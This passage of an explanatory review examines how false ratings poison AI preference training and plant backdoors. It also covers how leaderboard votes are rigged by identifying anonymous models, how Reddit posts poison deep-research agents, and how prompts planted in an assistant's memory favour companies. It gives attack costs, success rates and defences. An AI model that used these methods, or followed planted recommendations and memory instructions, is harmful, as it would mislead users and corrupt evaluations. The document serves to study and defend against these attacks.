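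The attack's success depended more on the number of false ratings than on their share. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 false ratings about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false statement 73% of the time. False ratings made up about 1% of the total, compared with 10% in the main test.

The attack was much less effective on open-ended questions. The model kept its original answers about invented animals and financial news even when 40% of the 5,000 training examples were false. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them false, it gave false answers 16% of the time. People mostly ask assistants open-ended questions, so the 65% figure overstates what an attacker with a few hundred ratings could achieve.

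Insecure code was the exception, and after training, 60% of the model's programs left out a standard check that a connection is secure. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier because the model could already write code with or without the check, so the ratings only had to change which one it tended to write. An attacker may therefore find it easier to reinforce bad behavior a model is already capable of than to teach it a new fact.

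The second training method, DPO, learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferred. Hillel and colleagues describe its results as comparable to those of KTO, but DPO's 11% is far below KTO's 65%. The experiments used small models and didn't include the filters a commercial developer might apply. A search for near-duplicates would easily find hundreds of conversations that promote the same sentence, unless the attacker varied the wording well.

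### When a fixed number of false examples is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in ordinary training text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, giving larger models proportionately more text. They needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents at every size to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

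The collective-action guarantee of Hardt and colleagues helps explain this, since it depends on how many ordinary examples contain the attackers' signal, not on the size of the whole dataset. No ordinary example contains a backdoor's trigger or mentions an animal that the attacker has just invented, so in both cases that number is zero however large the dataset is.

When other people also ask about a subject, their genuine ratings counteract the false ones. Suppose that one rated conversation in 100,000 concerns a particular medicine, and attackers submit 200 false ratings about it. A developer with a million genuine ratings has only 10 about the medicine, so the false ratings outnumber them 20 to 1. A developer with 100 million has 1,000, which outnumber the false ratings 5 to 1. The number of false ratings needed to change an assistant's answers on an obscure subject should therefore not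 be enough on a popular one.

Hillel and colleagues took their ordinary ratings from a general dataset, which probably contained few ratings that contradicted the attacker's. A developer could measure how much honest disagreement protects a model by adding false ratings about an invented subject to a copy of its training data, along with a varying number of honest ratings about the same subject. This test would also show whether the developer's filters detect the attack.

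Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied the problem mathematically. Their attacker adds false comparisons between pairs of responses until the trained model behaves in a chosen way. They analysed DPO and the older method RLHF, which first trains a separate model to predict people's preferences and then uses its predictions as rewards. Both methods assume that people prefer response A to response B with probability

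1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the two responses' rewards.

An attacker who writes the whole dataset needs roughly λ × D²/0.28 comparisons to attack DPO. D is the distance between the starting model's parameters and those the attacker wants, and λ is how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. With λ = 1, a distance of 10 takes about 360 comparisons, and a distance of 20 takes about 1,440. Small changes in behaviour therefore take disproportionately few comparisons.

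Nika and colleagues prove that a certain number of attacker comparisons is enough, and this number grows with the amount of honest comparison data the developer already has. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because a smaller number might also be enough. The theory also suggests that the further the target is from the starting model, the better DPO resists attack compared with RLHF. Hillel and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this prediction, because although DPO did much better than KTO, they didn't include RLHF with a separate reward model.

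The attacker in this theory is much more powerful than a person with a thumbs-up button, because it knows everything about the training and can create pairs of responses with whatever properties it needs. The models in the theory are also much simpler than those behind commercial assistants.

### Rigging a leaderboard of AI models

Users' votes also affect which assistants rank highest. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names and adds the vote to a public leaderboard. It scores models with the same kind of formula as the one above, so a model gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

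Hiding the models' names from voters is an important defence, since someone who wants to promote a model first has to recognise its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that this was easy to do in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). They collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers using only which words each answer contained. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers distinguished most models from the others more than 95% of the time. Asking a model for its name also worked, but the site discards votes when an answer reveals the name.

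They then simulated attacks using records of about 1.7 million past votes:

| Change in the model's rank | False votes | Comparisons the attacker had to view |
|---|---|---|
| From 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The site chooses models nearly at random, so the target seldom appears and the attacker has to view far more comparisons than it votes on. Low-ranked models were easier to move partly because they had fewer genuine votes, a weakness they share with new products and obscure searches.

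Huang and colleagues give the cost of an attack as

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost per account) + N × (cost per action) + (cost of the classifiers),

where N is the number of actions, m is the most that one account may perform, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Without defences, the attacker needs one account and pays almost nothing per action, so the classifiers account for nearly all of the estimated $440. A limit of 100 actions per account would add little. Viewing 35,000 comparisons would take 350 accounts, which cost $35 at ten cents each.

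Refusing repeated prompts would be a much more effective defence if attackers had to train new classifiers for every prompt. At about $2.20 each time, 35,000 prompts would cost them $77,000. They could avoid most of that cost with a single classifier that works on new prompts. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that was trained to recognise 25 models and also worked on prompts it hadn't seen before. It picked the right model about 80% of the time, which was accurate enough to raise a target's rank.

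Min and colleagues also found a way to use comparisons that don't include the target. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between any two models can affect a third. An attacker can lower the score of the rival just above the target by voting for the rival's opponents, or by voting against models the rival has beaten, which makes those wins count for less.

With 20,000 manipulated comparisons, this method raised the target model by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared. It still raised the target by 5 or 6 places when the site never showed it. Min and colleagues report that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, but most of their tests used thousands. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess the models' names, the two versions of the method raised the target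 by an average of 5 and 3 places.

### Defending the leaderboard

One defence is to look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. Attackers can avoid this by following the public ranking in votes that don't involve their target. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing a slightly altered ranking, so that attackers who copy it can be identified by the errors they reproduce. Larger alterations catch more attackers, but they also mislead honest readers.

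Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards every vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning. Their manipulation methods still raised a model 6 or 7 places, compared with about 10 without the filter. The filter would also discard honest votes. If a model really does beat a rival 25% of the time, the filter would remove all of those wins.

Chatbot Arena's operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. The site already had bot detection and limits on use, and was adding logins and more bot checks. The operators can see data that outsiders can't, so their statement is some evidence that no manipulation took place, but they could miss a careful attacker, whose votes would look much like anyone else's.

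Anonymity may protect leaderboards for image generators even less. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, studied 22 models using prompts they had not chosen. For each prompt, they generated 30 images with every model and used an existing image-analysis model to turn each image into a list of numbers. They then matched an unknown image to the model whose average list was closest to the image's own, and were right 91% of the time. When they only had to decide whether one particular model had made the image, they were right 99% of the time.

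An attacker could use five images per model instead of 30 and still be correct about 85% of the time, for about $5.40 per prompt. Someone with access only to their own model would do much worse. In one version of that test, the method recognised 65% of the model's images but wrongly flagged 6% of other models' images. If all 22 models appear equally often, only about a third of the flagged images would come from the attacker's model.

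Naseh and colleagues also tested a defence that makes small changes to each image before people see it. The smallest changes reduced correct identification from 90% to 75%. The largest reduced it to 46% but were easier to see, which is a problem on a site where people judge how images look. The study measured only identification, so it doesn't show how many votes an attacker would need.

### How far the comparison with rankings goes

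Like rankings, assistants are easier to manipulate when they learn from little data. But the prices and success rates for manipulating rankings don't apply to assistants, because developers handle ratings differently and a trained model responds to them differently.

Most assistants change more slowly than rankings. Twitter updated its trends every five minutes. A developer that releases a model every few months has time to examine the ratings first, but the delay helps only if it does so. Anthropic may keep rated conversations for up to five years, so a patient group could spread its ratings over a long period. Cursor's faster cycle exposes it to sudden attacks but also lets it repair damage quickly. Because it trains mainly on reactions to the current version, an attacker might have to keep supplying false reactions.

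Developers can also test a new version before anyone uses it, whereas many ranking systems count votes immediately. These tests are good at finding a general decline, such as worse code. They are less useful against a false claim about one obscure subject, because a developer would have to think of asking about it. OpenAI's tests missed a change in ChatGPT's general manner, which should have been much easier to find than such a claim.

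Requiring paid accounts could make false ratings expensive. If every rater needed a $20 subscription, 200 accounts would cost an attacker $4,000, compared with $20 for phone-verified accounts at ten cents each. But users with free accounts can also rate answers, and Hillel and colleagues' attacker was a single user who submitted many ratings. A developer would need to limit each account's influence as well as charge for accounts.

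Researchers exposed Turkey's fake Twitter trends and Amazon's fake reviews using data that anyone could collect, but conversations with an assistant are private, so outsiders can't inspect the ratings people give it. Other users can't see a false rating either, so they can't counter it the way voters on the news site countered false down-votes, but they also can't copy it the way those voters copied false up-votes.

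A false rating of an assistant's answer can affect other answers too, as it did in Hillel and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, whereas a fake review on Steam lowers one game's score. The difference is one of degree, since the models behind modern feeds also generalise. The effect doesn't always spread far, given the poor results in open-ended answers.

Tracing false ratings may be harder too. Anthropic removes the link between a rating and the user's ID before using it, and doesn't combine ratings with the user's other conversations. Google stores reviewed feedback separately from the user's account. These steps protect privacy, but they also remove the easiest way to notice that, say, 300 ratings came from five accounts. A company could look for such patterns before it removes the link, but neither company's policy commits it to doing so.

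The effects of false ratings are also harder to remove from a trained model than false clicks are from a table like Navboost's. When someone opts out of training, their data remains in models already trained, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. A developer that discovers false ratings can restore an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did within about a day, but it loses any other improvements made since. It also has to know when the false ratings began. OpenAI knew which update had caused its problem, but a slow campaign might affect several versions before anyone notices.

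## AI assistants that quote what users post

False signals can also affect an assistant's answers without entering its training data. When someone asks ChatGPT for a good antivirus program, it may search the web, read some of the results and write an answer that cites a few of them. The search doesn't change the model, but votes, links and clicks help decide which posts the search finds, so manipulation can affect the answers as soon as it affects the search results.

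### From search to answer

*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded ChatGPT's searches as it answered 80 questions, 20 times each. In its fast mode, GPT-5.5 made one or two searches per question, found about 23 main pages and cited six or seven sources. It never searched for the user's exact words. Over 20 runs of the same question, it found 132 different pages on average, about 45% of which appeared in only one run.

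*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cites only pages that its own search retrieved. Retrieval explained 32% of the variation in citations, compared with 2.8% for the properties of the page. ChatGPT can also name brands it learned about in training without any supporting page, so planted posts are probably most useful to sellers it did not learn about in training.

The best evidence on votes comes from Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, asked it 10,000 questions three times each and compared the comments it used with others in the same threads. The typical used comment ranked at the 91st percentile by score within its thread, compared with the 45th for the typical unused one. The comments it used were also posted earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the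 rest.

Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.5% of those Reddit Answers selected. This doesn't prove that votes affect selection, because good comments both attract votes and answer questions well. But Glenski and Weninger's experiment showed that a single false down-vote can sharply lower a Reddit comment's score. A few organised down-votes might therefore hide a critical comment on the page and also keep it out of the answer.

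### Planting text for research agents

A deep-research agent runs many searches and combines the results into a long report. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions about 11 topics, such as restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages these agents found were on sites where users write the content, mainly Reddit. The same few pages often came up for differently worded questions, so an attacker wouldn't need to predict the exact question.

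The researchers' software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and added a short recommendation for an invented product or business to one page that often came up. The researchers posted nothing online. In the main test, the software added about 13 words to the end of that page's excerpt in the search results.

| System | Agent received the planted text | Report cited the page | Report named the invented product | Named it, if the agent had received the text |
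|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% | 38% |

The study's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text, but those figures are from the last column. The attack got the product named in 22–37% of all reports.

A real attacker can't choose which lines of a page a search engine will excerpt, so a second test added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, on three pages per topic. The planted words made up at most 4% of the text the agents retrieved, yet 18–31% of all reports named the product. The end of a thread is a poor position, and fake votes could move a comment higher.

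Success also depended on the topic. Agents often recommended an invented roadside assistance company but recommended an unknown cryptocurrency much less often. In a later test with 460 questions about supplements, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

Nobody moderated the planted text in these simulations. The overall success rate is the chance that the agent receives the text multiplied by the chance that it then names the product, so if moderators deleted half the planted comments before the agent retrieved them, success would fall by about half. The agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues couldn't attack commercial agents without posting on the live web, but they counted those agents' citations. Sites with user-written content supplied 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research and only 0.4% (3 of 748) in OpenAI's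 equivalent, so the two may differ greatly in their exposure to planted text.

### Whether a source's reputation matters

Tingwei Zhang said that language models treat a random Reddit comment and an article on a government website "almost the same", according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. His study didn't test this claim. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on newer models. They wrote documents that supported a false conclusion, varied the apparent source and style, and counted how often an agent's report endorsed the conclusion.

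| False document | Average of six open configurations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority institution, research paper | 61% | 54% |
| Medium-authority institution, research paper | 58% | 46% |
| Low-authority institution, research paper | 46% | 8% |
| High-authority institution, blog | 53% | 41% |
| High-authority institution, news article | 44% | 34% |
| High-authority institution, social media post | 38% | 28% |

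Reputation therefore has an effect, and a large one for Gemini. Gemini may have given these documents more weight than it would give web pages, because the researchers had to supply them directly instead of through its online search. The table does not include a low-authority social media post, the closest match to an anonymous Reddit comment. The rate for such a post would probably be lower than any in the table.

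The documents' position in the search results hardly mattered. The open agents endorsed the false conclusion 66% of the time when the documents were at the front and 65% when they were at the back. A manipulator therefore only has to get onto the list if the agent reads all ten results, whereas on an ordinary results page most of the benefit goes to whatever is at the top.

### Defences against planted text

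The surest defence is for the assistant to ignore every site where users write the content. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites, the average quality score of Co-STORM's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that the score mostly measures how well the model writes, so it may not reflect the loss of practical advice from people who have used a product or cancelled a contract.

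Filters for strange text failed because the planted sentences were more fluent than real comments. The researchers also concluded that checking the finished report wouldn't work, but this conclusion is weaker. They showed that a manipulated report resembles the clean report on the same question more than clean reports on the same topic resemble one another. Those clean reports answered different questions, so they would differ anyway. A fairer baseline would be the similarity between two clean reports on the same question.

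Zhu and colleagues tested two defences, separately and together. They told the agent to verify important claims, and they had a second agent check its report. Without either defence, one open system endorsed the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports, depending on the model. Using both reduced this to 15% with one model but only to 62% with another, probably because the second agent searched the same contaminated sources.

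### Peptide sellers on Reddit

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, short chains of amino acids that some companies sell without official approval. They moved these discussions to weekly threads (Tech Newsday, *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*, 2026). The moderators said sellers were secretly posting in the forum so that AI search engines would repeat their claims (Koebler, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, 2026).

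One moderator gave 404 Media the example of someone who posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app while asking for advice about cholesterol, waited for replies, and then added a link to the app "since people keep asking". The moderator believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments, but this is an inference. The reporting establishes only what the moderators saw and how they responded. Finding out whether such posts changed a chatbot's advice would require records of its answers from before and after the posts.

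Reddit announced its response on July 6. According to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), Reddit's systems had caught 25,000 "spammy posts and comments" a day in the first quarter, in addition to the fake votes it removes. Reddit said it was catching more spam because its tools had improved, not because spam had increased much. It now checks new accounts for suspicious signs before they can post, and uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour. Volunteers still made more than half of all removals in the second half of 2025.

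### What marketing firms claim

Marketers are more confident than the journalists' evidence justifies. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM creates Reddit content for brands, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of its posts within a day, though Reddit had since removed some of them. She has a commercial interest in saying that her service works.

A more detailed claim comes from Otterly, which sells software for tracking AI citations. In *Reddit GEO in 2026*, Tousseyn (2026) describes how the company set up four Reddit communities, posted nearly identical threads in them and added different amounts of artificial votes and replies. He writes that the communities had 3,740 AI citations after 60 days, but the article's summary gives 474. Reddit banned all four communities in June for content manipulation. Citations then declined gradually, so assistants apparently kept citing some deleted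 pages for weeks.

The ban is believable because it embarrasses the company. The citation counts are harder to trust. They also can't show which combination of votes and replies worked, because each combination was tried in only one community.

Tousseyn also reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations in the United States fell from 4.01% to 0.44% in August, and attributes the drop to a new version of ChatGPT. Promptwatch, another tracking company, also found a sharp drop, but Southern (2026) cautions in *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* that the usual explanation doesn't establish the cause. Whatever the cause, a single change at an AI company can affect Reddit's influence more than the removal of thousands of posts.

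### Marketing or deception

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means shaping content so that AI systems find, cite or repeat it. Much of it is harmless. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that, among pages on the same website, ChatGPT and competing assistants cite a page more often if its title and paragraphs match the questions people ask. Such pages also help human readers.

*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accepts that promoting products this way isn't inherently harmful, and distinguishes benign from malicious uses. Companies such as Sonos, General Motors and Spotify take part in Reddit discussions under their own names to answer customers and correct mistakes, according to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025). A good argument for considering this ordinary marketing is that an assistant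 will describe a company's products anyway, and may do so badly if the company never explains them.

Optimisation becomes deception when a seller pretends to be a customer, invents facts or buys votes to make a recommendation look popular. Even a recommendation from someone who discloses their employer can mislead once an assistant rewrites it. A Reddit user can see that an employee wrote the comment, but the assistant may repeat the praise without mentioning the employer. Wen and colleagues call this undisclosed commercial influence and want AI companies to disclose the influence in the answer. That would be difficult when the assistant can't tell who wrote the comment.

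### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Some companies try to influence AI assistants through their users. Microsoft (2026) described web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combines a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations.

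Microsoft's researchers examined 60 days of links from email traffic and found 50 such requests from 31 companies, including health and financial businesses. All the companies were legitimate businesses. Free tools made the buttons easy to add. The count covers attempts, whether or not they worked. Microsoft said that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier cases.

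This resembles the 2013 experiments in which a web page secretly added searches and videos to a visitor's history. Each attack affects one person, so an attacker needs many visitors instead of many fake accounts. Google used recent searches for ten minutes. An assistant's memory can last much longer, but users can usually inspect it and delete what they didn't write.

### Search spam again, with one answer

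Manic (2026) predicts in *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm* that paid Reddit posts will stop working, as paid links did after Google's Penguin update. The pattern is similar so far. People trusted Reddit because its users seemed to have nothing to sell, its influence attracted sellers, and the platforms began to look for them. Marketers have also used bots on Reddit to promote products and influence Google's results. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes one called ReplyGuy, which looked for suitable discussions and replied with promotions.

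Google's Penguin update against link spam would be harder to repeat for AI assistants. Google could discount a spam link because it controlled the ranking and could see both sites. A planted Reddit comment sits among genuine ones, and Reddit controls the comment while another company may run the assistant. Penalising the brand that the comment praises would also let rivals sabotage it by planting the praise themselves, just as spammers once bought bad links to their competitors' sites.

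The larger change for readers is that an assistant can present one person's comment as general opinion. A spam page in a list of ten search results still appears beside nine others, and its address may look suspicious. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, an assistant turned a planted sentence about an invented restaurant in Austin into a statement that the place was "highly recommended". The assistant's report linked to the Reddit thread, but its wording suggested that many people recommended the restaurant when only one comment did. Honest comments change in the same way. Goyal and colleagues found that words such as "I" and "my" fell from 3.3% of the text in quoted comments to 0.06% in the answers that Reddit Answers wrote from them, so one person's experience reads as advice for everyone.

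Few readers check the sources that an AI answer cites. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1% of people who saw an AI summary clicked on one of its sources, while 15% clicked on an ordinary result when there was no summary. Each cited source may also have more influence than a search result did. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cites fewer pages than Google or Perplexity, but that each page has more influence on the answer.

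Outsiders will also find this manipulation harder to document than a Google bomb, which anyone could confirm by searching for "miserable failure". Because ChatGPT finds different pages each time, a person who gets a suspicious answer may not see it again when they repeat the question. Investigators would have to ask the same question many times, save the sources, and compare how often a product appears before and after someone removes the posts that promote it.
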